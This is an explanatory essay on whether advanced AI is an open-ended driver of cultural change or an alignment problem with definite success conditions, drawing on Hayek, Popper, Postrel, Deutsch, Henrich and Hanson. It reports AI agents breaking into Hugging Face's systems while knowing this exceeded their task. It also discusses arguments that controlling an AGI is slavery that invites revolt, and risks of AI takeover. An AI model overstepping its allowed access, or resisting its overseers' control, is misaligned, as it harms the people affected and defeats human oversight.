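# Advanced AI: an open-ended driver of cultural change, or a problem to be solved?

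## What the two views claim

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people do. Its most advanced form, superintelligence, would be far better than any human expert at nearly every such task. Writers disagree about when such systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be. More fundamentally, they disagree about whether advanced AI is a force that will keep changing economies and cultures for the foreseeable future, or a technical problem that must be solved before the most powerful systems exist.

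People who hold the open-ended view see advanced AI as a continuing driver of growth and cultural change. They think people can influence where it goes and repair much of the damage, but will never finish dealing with it. Many who hold this view also favour decentralised trial and error over central control, an attitude the writer Virginia Postrel calls dynamism. Großmann (2026) states the view's position on safety in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*: keeping AI safe is "an ongoing challenge", and no property that engineers verify in a model can end it.

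Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour accord with what specified people intend or value. Holders of the problem view think that aligning advanced AI is a problem with definite success conditions, and that developers must meet those conditions before they build the most powerful systems, because a mistake at that stage may be impossible to correct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the problem for more than twenty years, wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

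The two camps would see success differently. Under the problem view, it would have a date, at least in principle. For instance, the signatories of a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute want a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build such systems safely and keep them under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Both conditions depend on what people accept, so they are vaguer than an engineer's load test, but they could still be met.

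Under the open-ended view, success has to be maintained from year to year and can lapse. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would stop asking how to align AI with human values and instead ask an older question, "How can we live together?" By that standard, things are going well as long as groups that may never agree still settle their conflicts peacefully and AI systems keep adjusting to the norms of the people around them.

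### The terms

An AI system is misaligned when its conduct departs from what the people in charge of it intended. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, reports that agents recognised that the attack was outside what their task allowed and took part anyway. Misalignment does not require harm, and an aligned system can still cause an accident.

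A success condition is a stated condition that, once met, means a problem counts as solved. A simple example is "The agent takes no action outside an approved list." Großmann grants that engineers can meet narrow targets like this in restricted settings, but he denies that they can guarantee alignment in every situation a system may encounter once deployed.

Cultural evolution is change in ideas, norms and skills through variation, copying and selection, which means that some variants survive better than others. For example, families vary in how they put their children to bed, and new parents copy their own parents, their friends and the books they read. Routines that end in screaming every night die out, while those that parents can live with spread. Nobody needs to know why a routine works, and Leibo and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people depend on many inherited practices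 they could not explain. Selection does not guarantee that the result is good for children, because a routine spreads as long as parents keep copying it.

Value drift is gradual change in what a society or a lineage of agents cares about. Großmann points to attitudes on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech, where views that were common a few decades ago may now be unacceptable. AI systems could drift too. If each model learned partly from the previous model's output and came out slightly more eager to please, the tenth might be a flatterer even though no engineer chose to build one. According to Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the economist Robin Hanson recasts fears of AI doom as one part of a broader unease about changing values and the future.

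Lock-in is the fixing of values or institutions so that later generations cannot change them. For example, a government could hand its courts and police to AI systems that enforce the present legal code, and leave later parliaments no power to amend the code or the systems. Drift and lock-in are opposite problems, and both are harder to deal with because the surest way to stop values from drifting is to lock them in.

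### A formal definition of open-endedness

The claim that a process "never ends" is hard to argue about without a definition. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) offer one based on an observer who tries to predict what comes next.

A system turns out a sequence of results, $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. They might be scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. The observer has seen everything up to time $t$ and uses it to predict the result at a later time $T$. The error of that prediction is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for its average over chance. The system is novel if

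$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future result, and some still later result will be harder to predict. The error need not rise at every step. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that, for any one future result, having seen more of the history always makes the prediction better. A system that is both novel and learnable is open-ended for that observer.

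Three examples show how much the two conditions exclude. In each, the observer's error is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. The first is a series of fair coin tosses, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The observer forecasts the share of heads so far, and the average error is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{4t}$. The second is the repeating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, which the observer has already spotted, so the error is zero. The third is a random walk, in which a coin toss moves a counter up or down by one at each step. The observer forecasts that the counter will stay where it is, and the average error is $T-t$.

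| Process | Seen 10, predicting no. 11 | Seen 10, predicting no. 20 | Seen 10, predicting no. 100 | Seen 50, predicting no. 100 | Seen 99, predicting no. 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.255 | 0.253 |
| Repeating pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 1 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 1 |

Novelty requires that an observer who has seen only ten results make larger errors when predicting results further ahead. The coin fails this test because toss 100 is exactly as hard to predict as toss 11. It is weakly learnable, since the observer's estimate of the odds keeps improving a little. The repeating pattern is neither novel nor learnable, because the observer's error stays at zero. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the point about noise with a television showing static. They also describe the opposite failure, in which someone keeps switching the television to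 arbitrary channels. Every switch may bring a surprise, but the sequence is not learnable because the channels already seen don't help the observer guess the next one.

A random walk meets the definition of open-endedness even though it has no direction. The definition requires surprise that experience can reduce, but it doesn't require improvement. A society whose values wandered at random, with each generation starting from where the last one stopped, would satisfy both formulas. Hughes and colleagues leave judgments of worth to the observer, whose choice of error measure determines which features of the results are interesting. Calling AI-driven culture open-ended in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it is good.

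Open-endedness also depends on who is watching and for how long. A student of aerospace engineering may find a stream of new aircraft designs surprising and instructive, while a mouse learns nothing from them and an alien with vast knowledge of the field sees nothing new. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, looked open-ended at first but stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues also judged that foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots) were not open-ended as long as that data stayed fixed. A system stops being open-ended for people once its results become too complex for them to learn from.

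### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Is AI an open-ended process or a problem to be solved?" combines at least three questions: what advanced AI is, whether anyone can resolve its dangers permanently, and what people should do now. Answering one does not determine the answers to the others.

Someone can hold the open-ended view of what AI is and the problem view of what to do about the next system. People can think about medicine in the same way. Hardly anybody expects medical research to end, and new drugs will keep bringing new side effects, but a regulator still refuses to license a drug that has failed its trial.

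Hughes and colleagues come close to this combination. They argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and they suspect that some of its safety failures may be impossible to foresee, so people and machines would have to solve them as they appear. Yet they also treat several safety problems, such as whether people can understand and direct the system's output, as "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from the view of AI as a problem to be solved and also reaches a mixed position. He sets a definite condition for success, roughly that people avoid losing control to AIs and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, but he does not require permanent safety and says that it is not for us to "solve the whole future".

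Großmann quotes MIRI's call for a halt as evidence that its supporters think alignment can be solved once and for all. They may think so, but the call doesn't depend on it. A rule against proceeding until a condition is met can be worth having even if later systems will need new conditions. Großmann also warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures that are already needed, such as making institutions more resilient. That is a good reason to start on those measures today, but it doesn't show that developers should go ahead with superintelligence in the meantime.

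A person could also consistently believe that alignment has a definite solution and oppose a halt, because they think engineers will find that solution only by building and testing stronger systems.

### An assistant with a billion users

Suppose that a billion people use the same AI assistant every day. When they draft an angry message, it suggests a calmer one. When a parent asks about a child who refuses to go to bed, it usually recommends explaining and bargaining rather than giving orders. Each piece of advice is sensible, and most users are grateful for it. After ten years, people argue less sharply, and parents negotiate with their children more and command them less. This example contains all the ingredients of cultural evolution, which are variation, copying and selection. The assistant narrows variation by giving everyone similar advice, and users copy that advice on an enormous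 scale. Users also select by keeping what suits them, and the company selects by keeping the versions of the assistant that users rate highly.

Someone who holds the problem view would first ask whether the assistant did what its users and makers intended, whether it deceived anybody, and whether it resisted correction. On this view, if it behaved well in all these respects, alignment succeeded, and the change in family life, however large, is a matter for parents and politics. If the makers had promised to leave family norms alone, they have a measurable failure to fix. The case would be alarming if the assistant had also taught its users not to want it corrected, because the error might then be impossible to undo.

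A holder of the open-ended view would doubt that those conditions stay the same for ten years. A system's actions may change the preferences by which people later judge it, a difficulty Großmann calls performative target shift. By the end of the decade, parents will probably approve of the assistant's bedtime advice because they have grown used to it, so their approval proves little. On this view, it matters more whether other ways of arguing and of raising children survive, and whether people can notice the change, dispute it and turn to something else. Leibo and colleagues would let different communities shape the norms of the assistants they use, which would restore some of the variation that a single adviser removes.

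The problem view needs a standard for judging the assistant. If that standard is what parents valued at the start, holding the assistant to it permanently begins to look like lock-in. If it is what they value at the end, the assistant has helped set the standard by which it is judged. People who hold the open-ended view don't have to choose between these standards, but they do have to explain how anyone would know that the change had gone wrong, and whether they would know in time to act.

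## Where the evolutionary view of progress comes from

Most of the arguments behind the open-ended view are older than modern AI. Economists, philosophers and researchers of cultural evolution developed them to explain how societies learn and why central plans for progress tend to fail. Nearly all of these arguments rely on the assumption that many people are trying different things independently and that people survive their mistakes.

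### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek spent years debating whether governments could plan an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the planners had misunderstood their task. If one mind held all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But each person has only a few pieces of this knowledge, some of them incomplete or in conflict with other people's.

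Hayek grants that a panel of experts may be best placed to gather scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge is humbler. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. A central office can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wants to leave decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

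That man knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices make up for his ignorance. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes more expensive and its users economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those substitutes economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know what made tin more expensive.

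Hayek's argument depends on a world that keeps changing, since he thinks economic problems arise only because of change. It also depends on a signal that informs people of the changes. The price of tin rises when tin becomes scarce, but no price rises when an AI assistant makes its users slightly worse at settling their own quarrels. Anyone who extends the argument from markets to culture has to explain what signals changes there in place of prices.

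In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he first gave in 1968, Hayek (2002) also argues that competition between firms is worth its considerable cost only when nobody can predict the result, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. Competition works by disappointing people, who then change their plans. Its merits are hard to test, because an observer measuring how well it discovers useful facts would have to know beforehand which facts were there to find. Hayek concludes that the only possible test is to compare whole societies, and he believes that those relying on competition have clearly done better historically. This defence is reasonable when there are many societies to compare, but it would help much less with a technology that reached all of them at once.

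Hayek applied the same reasoning to values. In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an extract from *The Constitution of Liberty* published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, he writes that there would be little case for liberty if anyone were omniscient. Because people rarely know who knows best, it matters more that somebody can try something than that everybody can. The aims of a free society are also open. A new aim starts with a few people and may become the aim of most, and nobody can say what the next generation will find good or beautiful. Groups with the "wrong" beliefs decline, and the aims of successful groups spread. Hayek adds that it would be a mistake to infer from this process what people ought to value.

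He acknowledges that freedom brings "the possibility of serious failure or relapse even for the majority", and he promises only a high probability of a net gain. Those odds are good for a society that expects to survive its losses, but not for one that a single loss could destroy.

Hayek does not object to organisation as such, but he thinks a society stops experimenting when one agency gains the exclusive right and power to keep others from trying. He was thinking mainly of governments, and already feared that new technology would give them the means to do this. The same objection would apply to a company or an AI system with that power, so his argument does not always favour building the next system.

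In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the people who reach ambitious goals often weren't aiming at them, because the steps that lead to a great discovery seldom resemble it. For example, vacuum tubes made the first electronic computers possible, but the people who developed them weren't trying to build computers. Someone who judged inventions by their resemblance to a computer would have rejected vacuum tubes.

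Lehman and Stanley had already tested the idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots in a maze. A program bred the robots' control systems over many generations by keeping some, altering them slightly and trying again. One version kept the robots that finished nearest to the exit, but the maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the robots got stuck in them. The other version ignored the exit and kept robots that finished somewhere new. On the harder of two mazes, the search for novelty found a way out in 39 of 40 attempts, compared with 3 of 40 for the search for the exit.

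The result depends on the maze being closed, because a robot that keeps finishing in new places inside it will sooner or later finish at the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could reach new places by wandering off, and the search for novelty rarely found the exit. A robot's failure also does no harm. Stanley and Lehman limit their claim to ambitious goals, and accept that people can plan for modest ones when they know the steps. If alignment is an ambitious goal in this sense, the decisive idea may come from research that nobody would class as alignment research. That is a good reason to fund many kinds of research, but it doesn't justify releasing dangerous systems before anyone has had the idea.

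### Catching errors while they are small

Hayek's arguments and the maze experiments show why people should try many things. The philosopher Karl Popper was more concerned with what they should do when a trial goes wrong. In a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society* (reprinted by the software blogger leontrolski in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, 2022), he compared two kinds of social reformer.

The reformer Popper calls a Utopian engineer reasons that rational action needs an aim, so politicians must settle their ultimate aim and draw up a blueprint of the ideal society before they do anything. The piecemeal engineer may also have an ideal, but works on the worst evils of the day and changes one institution at a time. The piecemeal engineer can find agreement more easily, because people who suffer can say so, while hardly anyone can judge whether a design for a whole society would work.

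Popper objected that rebuilding a society from a blueprint causes years of inconvenience, so its rulers must learn to ignore complaints. They will then miss the reasonable complaints along with the unreasonable ones, and can no longer tell whether their measures are working. He also objected that the work takes so long that ideals change before it is finished. A later generation may find that the steps already taken lead away from what it wants, and if it changes course, the same thing can happen again. The plan could be defended only by believing in one unchanging ideal that reason can discover. Großmann's worry about shifting targets descends from this second objection.

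The Utopian replies that people can learn about large changes only by making them. Popper answers that people run social experiments all the time, whenever a government introduces a new tax or somebody opens a shop. These trials take place under real conditions and leave the rest of society as it was, so people can see which change caused which result. They must also say beforehand what they expect, because a society that doesn't check results against expectations may learn very little, even from large changes. In a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes, Popper's engineer goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

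In defending small steps, Popper assumes that when a piecemeal reform fails, the harm "is not very great" and putting it right is "not very difficult". This is plausible for the reforms he was discussing, such as health insurance and arbitration courts. A change to an assistant that a billion people use is small to an engineer, but it alters a great many conversations on the same day. Whether it counts as piecemeal depends on how far its effects spread before anyone can reverse it.

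Both camps can use his comparison with mechanical engineering. Engineers design whole factories in advance, as a Utopian may point out, but Popper replies that they can do so only because earlier engineers made all sorts of mistakes with simpler machines. Before putting a new engine into production, a manufacturer builds a model and improves it bit by bit, rather than relying on a drawing alone. People who hold the open-ended view can take this to show that safety comes from experience with working machines, while those who hold the problem view can point out that the manufacturer finishes the trials before production starts.

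In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel turned these ideas into a political division between dynamism and stasis. She told C-SPAN that the title alludes to Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. She defines dynamism as "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation". She divides the supporters of stasis into reactionaries, who want stability and often look for it in an idealised past, and technocrats, who are happy with change as long as someone directs it according to a plan.

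Technocrats believe in the "one best way", a phrase that Postrel traces to Frederick Taylor's efforts to make factory work scientific. Her example is an American petrol rationing plan from the oil crisis of the 1970s. It would have allowed drivers up to 41 gallons a month, but only 37 in cities with fair public transport and 33 in cities with good public transport. The plan depended on officials in Washington knowing which drivers needed the extra four gallons. Postrel observes that technocrats can agree on having a plan but not on whose plan to use. Dynamists don't have to agree about the future. They need only a few general rules that seldom change and leave people free to try different things.

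One of Postrel's cases bears directly on the demand for success conditions. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration halted most sales of silicone breast implants, and its commissioner said that the law "requires a positive demonstration of safety". The agency still allowed implants for women who had lost a breast to surgery, if they joined clinical studies, but refused them to women who wanted larger breasts. Postrel objects that the agency was judging whose reasons mattered but presented its decision as science. Her objection also applies to any test that an AI system must pass before release, since somebody has to decide which risks and benefits count. But a woman who chooses an implant takes most of the risk herself, while a dangerous AI system may harm people who never agreed to its release.

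Postrel's favourite example of learning by mistakes is Disneyland. Walt Disney planned the Autopia ride to teach children the rules of the road, but they crashed into one another and wrecked 30 of the 36 cars, so the park rebuilt the ride to keep the cars in their lanes. The park also dropped a live circus after its animals kept escaping. Disneyland improved because its staff could see what had gone wrong and the damage was repairable. It also had competitors, so visitors who disliked the changes could go elsewhere.

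Near the start of the book, Postrel asks whether people see mistakes as permanent disasters or as "the correctable by-products of experimentation". She presents this as a question of outlook, but in practice it depends on the mistake. People can repair a ride but not an extinction, whatever their outlook. *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue* (Lizka, 2025) excerpts an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who has applied Postrel's distinction to AI. Toner accepts that a catastrophe could end dynamism itself.

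### Problems that never run out

The physicist David Deutsch defends a bold version of the open-ended view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He takes from Popper the idea that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise them. He sums up his view in two maxims, that problems are inevitable and that they are soluble.

The second maxim comes from an argument about physics. If people want to bring about some change, such as curing a disease, either a law of nature forbids it or they could do it if they knew how. If no law forbids it, they lack only knowledge, which people can create. The first maxim follows from the fact that knowledge is never complete or free of error. Every solution puts people in a new situation, with problems they could not have foreseen. For example, antibiotics cured infections that used to kill, but their widespread use bred bacteria that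 resist them.

"Soluble" means that a solution exists and that people could find it, though not necessarily in time. Deutsch knows that whole civilisations have died because they lacked knowledge they might have discovered, and he concludes that people should learn faster. Since nobody can prevent a disaster that nobody foresees, a society's best protection is the knowledge and wealth to recover from it, and a society that slows down to be safe will have less of both. This argument is persuasive when the danger comes from outside, like an asteroid or a new virus, but less so when the research itself creates the danger, because learning faster may then bring on the problem before the solution.

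Deutsch also separates ordinary AI, which pursues whatever aim its makers give it, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations as people do. He thinks such a program would be a person, whatever it was made of. In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that its makers could not control its thinking and still get its creativity. To specify in advance what it may think, they would have to know what it was going to discover, and then they wouldn't need it. He adds that holding it to their own aims would be slavery and would give it reason to revolt. He would raise AGIs much as people raise children, as future members of an open society.

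So he shares many pessimists' doubt that anyone can control such a mind, but he isn't alarmed by it, partly because he thinks any mind that can create explanations can in principle understand whatever another such mind understands, given enough time and memory. Humans could use the same technology to increase their own speed and memory, so AGIs need not leave them behind.

Deutsch does not object to controlling ordinary AI, so his argument applies only if the most capable systems turn out to be people in his sense. A system could be good enough at planning and persuasion to take power from humans without ever creating what he would call an explanation. Even if the systems are people, and humans could in principle understand them given enough time, the faster side in a conflict may win before the slower one catches up. Raising AGIs like children also assumes that they would respond to upbringing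 roughly as children do, but an AGI would lack children's long evolutionary history of living among people.

### How many people it takes

These writers assume that more people trying more things will lead to more progress. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made that claim precise in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), with a model of how a skill such as making fish hooks improves or decays from one generation to the next.

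In the model, $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is hard, so most of them fall short. Now and then a lucky guess or a happy accident makes someone better than the person they copied. Skill among the learners follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Two numbers describe the copying:

- $\alpha$ is the gap between the expert's skill and the most common level of skill among the learners. It is large when the skill is hard to learn.
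- $\beta$ measures how widely the learners' results vary.

Let $m$ be the most common level of skill in the present generation. For a Gumbel distribution, the average is $m + 0.577\beta$, where 0.577 is Euler's constant, rounded. The best of $N$ people can be expected to reach $m + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that person and falls short by $\alpha$, so its most common level is $m + \beta(0.577 + \ln N) - \alpha$. The spread stays the same, which means that the average moves by as much as the most common level does:

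$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Here $\Delta \bar z$ is the change in average skill over one generation. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, one of whom may do exceptionally well and be copied by the next generation. The two cancel out when the number of learners is $N = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$, which is about 616 for $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$. Average skill rises in groups larger than this and falls in smaller ones, even if their members are equally clever.

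| Learners | Change in average skill, $\beta = 1$ | Change in average skill, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −4.41 |
| 616 | 0.00 | −3.50 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −2.56 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.39 | +0.20 |

Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago, and over the following millennia its people gave up some complex skills, including making bone tools. In his account, the islanders had too few learners to maintain those skills after they were isolated.

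Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues rejected this use of the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that such models link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological record and with what is known of living peoples. The formula's result depends heavily on whom people copy. If each child learned from a parent and ignored the village expert, the change in average skill would be $-\alpha + 0.577\beta$. This expression doesn't include population size, so with the same numbers as before, average skill would fall by 6.42 every generation however many people there were.

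The objection is strong against explaining prehistory by population size, but the arithmetic still holds where learners can identify and copy the best performer. This is fairly easy with fish hooks, because a bad hook catches few fish. It is much harder with raising children or governing, where people disagree about what counts as doing it well and may wait decades for the results.

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of reducing variety. Halving $\beta$ raises the break-even point from 616 learners to about 675,000. The formula also counts only independent attempts, so a thousand people who follow the same advice and make the same mistake contribute little more than one person. An AI assistant could help by making skills easier to learn, which would lower $\alpha$. But if it also led its users to try the same things, it would lower both $\beta$ and the number of independent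 learners. A billion users might then discover less than a few thousand people working separately.

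## Robin Hanson's case for letting values change

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. He trusts cultural evolution more than Hayek, who thought it a mistake to infer what people ought to value from the way successful cultures spread. Hanson argues that human values would change beyond recognition even if nobody built another AI, and that AIs will inherit much of human culture. He concludes that people who could accept strange human descendants should also accept strange artificial ones. He also thinks that any power strong enough to stop values from changing would itself be very dangerous.

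In 2023 Hanson recorded conversations about this with more than a dozen people. Lantz, a game designer, published condensed paraphrases of the conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson.

### Values without AI

Hanson starts from three assumptions in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. People are culturally plastic, so they can grow up to value very different things. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. That pace will probably rise more than fifty-fold within the next century or so. If all three assumptions are right, humanity's descendants will soon have values very unlike today's, even if they are all human. Some of these descendants may arrive within the lifetimes of people living now and have more power than those people.

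Lantz reports rough figures that Hanson gave Mowshowitz for how long the world economy has taken to double. In a later post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson suggests that an economy of digital minds might double every few months, or faster. He uses "digital minds" to mean human-level AIs and "ems", which are working copies of human brains in software. The last row of the table uses three months for "every few months".

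| Economy | Time to double | Doublings in an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years ago | 250,000 years | 0.0003 |
| A few hundred years ago | 1,000 years | 0.08 |
| Today | 15 years | 5.3 |
| Digital minds | 3 months | 320 |

These growth figures are better evidence that living conditions will change quickly than that values will change equally fast. If culture kept pace with growth, someone in the last of these economies would live through sixty times as much cultural change as a person does today. But nobody has a unit for measuring values, and an economy can double by producing more of the same things.

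As an example of how much values can change, Hanson told Mowshowitz that many ancient people would be upset to learn that their descendants talk back to authority, care more about romance than family duty and no longer worship the old gods. In his view, farming rewarded obedience and hierarchy, and as people grew richer they partly went back to the looser habits of foragers. He thinks argument had little to do with these changes.

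Grace replied that the values that change most are instrumental, held for the sake of something else. She sees core values beneath them, such as experiencing happiness, that have changed much less. She wouldn't mind if her taste in food changed, but she would mind if she stopped caring whether she had food she enjoyed. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that hardly anyone knows which of their own wants are basic. People may want profits in order to be liked, or the reverse. He also couldn't find a principle for deciding how general a value worth preserving should be. Someone might accept losing a song as long as hip hop survived, losing hip hop as long as music survived, or even losing music as long as people enjoyed something equally complex and difficult.

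Grace didn't think she needed such a principle. She was sure she wouldn't value a world in which a number in a ledger kept rising and nobody experienced anything. Her reply is sound, because people can tell that silence isn't music even if they can't say how far music could change before it stopped being music. Hanson's better point is that conscious experience might be cheap to add to AIs, and that customers might pay for it. Grace doubted both, and thought people might even prefer assistants without it.

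Mowshowitz expects that the average ancient Greek would approve of much of the modern world after getting over the shock. In a reply to Hanson, Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. On one traditional view, Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, so if he had prevented its abolition, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. This view can't reassure Hanson much, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values.

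Carlsmith then argues that if Hanson is right, and values will drift until the future is worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more. Hanson often points out that people today are glad the ancients didn't fix their descendants' values. But nearly every creature is glad that it got its own values. Creatures devoted to maximising suffering would be glad too, Carlsmith notes, and their gratitude wouldn't show that their makers had chosen well.

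### AIs as descendants

In an essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson makes a more original claim, that AIs are "literally our descendants". He bases this on defining a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person shape their own and their descendants' behaviour. For billions of years most of these were in DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. Developers are now giving AIs habits such as laughter, friendship, inquiry and respect for law, because people want AIs they can work and live with. Those AIs will help to build better ones and pass the habits on.

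Hanson compares the first AIs to people leaving Earth. He thinks it would be a mistake to forbid people to leave on the grounds that space is so large that its inhabitants will eventually dominate. Everyone who could leave is on Earth now, and the people of space will be their descendants. He sees AI as a similar expansion into a larger space of possible minds.

Hanson doesn't expect AI values to resemble human values forever. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his summary of the 2023 conversations, he predicts that AI values will drift along with human values while AIs are a small part of the economy, and will keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it. When Mowshowitz described Hanson's view as being that alignment is easy in the short run and impossible in the long run, Hanson agreed.

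Carlsmith objects that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have human-like values. The attack on Hugging Face slightly supports this objection, because the agents knew the relevant norm and broke it anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a stronger version of the objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can predict little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, just as they could have predicted little from natural selection about humans inventing ice cream or contraception. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that this argument is too broad, because it would also imply that any descendants changed by selection or training would lack value and kill whoever was weaker. He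 also doubts that training reveals nothing about later behaviour, and that people will lose all influence after an early stage, since they might have a long period in which to reward good behaviour and react to bad.

Hanson is right that an argument from unpredictability alone would condemn human descendants too. But human children have a long record of growing stronger than their ageing parents, and most don't kill them, while AIs have no such record. Mowshowitz made a similar point when Hanson described competition as the driver of most historical change. People have seen what that competition leads to, but he thought that building artificial general intelligence would introduce a very different driver of change.

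### Which loyalties evolution can support

Hanson regards AIs as descendants, but many people fear them. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the tendency to treat AIs as outsiders partly to prejudice and partly to "fear of change". He suspects that people's views on AI depend mainly on how strongly they take the human side. In his experience, people who take it more strongly also tend to trust human nature more, expect worse of AIs and care less about what AIs might experience.

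*Fertile Factions* contains Hanson's test of whether evolution could directly support a given kind of partiality. A faction is any group that someone might favour, and it is fertile if favouring it spreads, on average, that person's genes or memes (ideas and habits that pass from mind to mind). Families are fertile because relatives share genes and usually much of their culture, but a generation is not, since later generations carry the same genes and memes. Hanson says that Earth-dwellers are not a fertile faction either as long as nobody lives in space, and he thinks the same is true of biological humans.

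Evolution could not have selected directly for loyalty to an infertile faction. Hanson supposes that it selected for many particular loyalties, which people then generalised into a habit of favouring whoever seemed most like themselves. AIs seem about as different from people as anything can, so this habit leads people to disfavour them. He also expects that creatures that are loyal to a lineage and let it adapt will outlast creatures that are loyal to their present form.

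The test works only if AIs carry human culture forward, so it can't be used to show that they do. It also measures the number of copies rather than how much of the original survives. Suppose that humans would pass on a hundred habits and values that somebody cares about, while AIs would pass on only five of them but become a thousand times as numerous as the humans they replaced. There would be fifty times as many copies in total, but ninety-five of the hundred habits and values would have disappeared. By Hanson's test, favouring humans would look like a mistake, but a person who cared about all hundred could reasonably disagree.

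Mowshowitz defended being partial. He thought the difference between humans and AIs was a good guide to other differences that people care about, and he didn't want to be indifferent between all the ways in which powerful minds might rearrange the universe. Aaronson objected further that evolution can't settle which loyalties people ought to have, because that takes moral reasoning. He also distinguished wanting one's own group to dominate from wanting it to survive, which many more people would defend. This distinction seriously weakens Hanson's comparison, because somebody can welcome settlers in space and still object if the settlers plan to kill everyone on Earth.

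Hanson also complains of a double standard. People expect their grandchildren to have minds of their own, but demand AIs that he describes as "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He has a point about anyone who wants AIs to obey present values forever. But most people expect their descendants not to murder them or overthrow the government, so asking the same of AIs is not a stricter standard. Carlsmith adds that choosing which mind to create differs from brainwashing a mind that exists. Somebody who diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that creates another hasn't brainwashed anyone.

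### A thousand years in a decade

Aaronson was less worried about how much the world would change than about how fast. People might accept a change of one per cent in each generation, he said, even if the changes added up to a very different world. A sudden takeover would be far more alarming, partly because people would have much less chance to influence whatever replaced them. He also looked for continuity. He has little in common with himself at the age of two, but he can trace a series of earlier selves in which each recognised the one before.

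Hanson replied that AI will change continuously too, since each version will be much like the last. The change may be continuous for the AIs but not for the people who live alongside them. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of the previous generation's values, about half of the original values are left after 69 generations. That takes about 1,700 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If a new generation of AIs arrives every six months, it takes less than 35 years, so someone who was a student at the start would still be working at the end.

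In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Hanson says he isn't sure why he should care about clock time, as opposed to the rate at which the most important creatures experience events. One reason is that people need years to raise children, change careers or vote out a government, and they can't speed these things up to match the speed of software. Hanson recognises part of this problem in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, where he hopes that older minds can retire peacefully and live off their investments, but says that this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at present rates.

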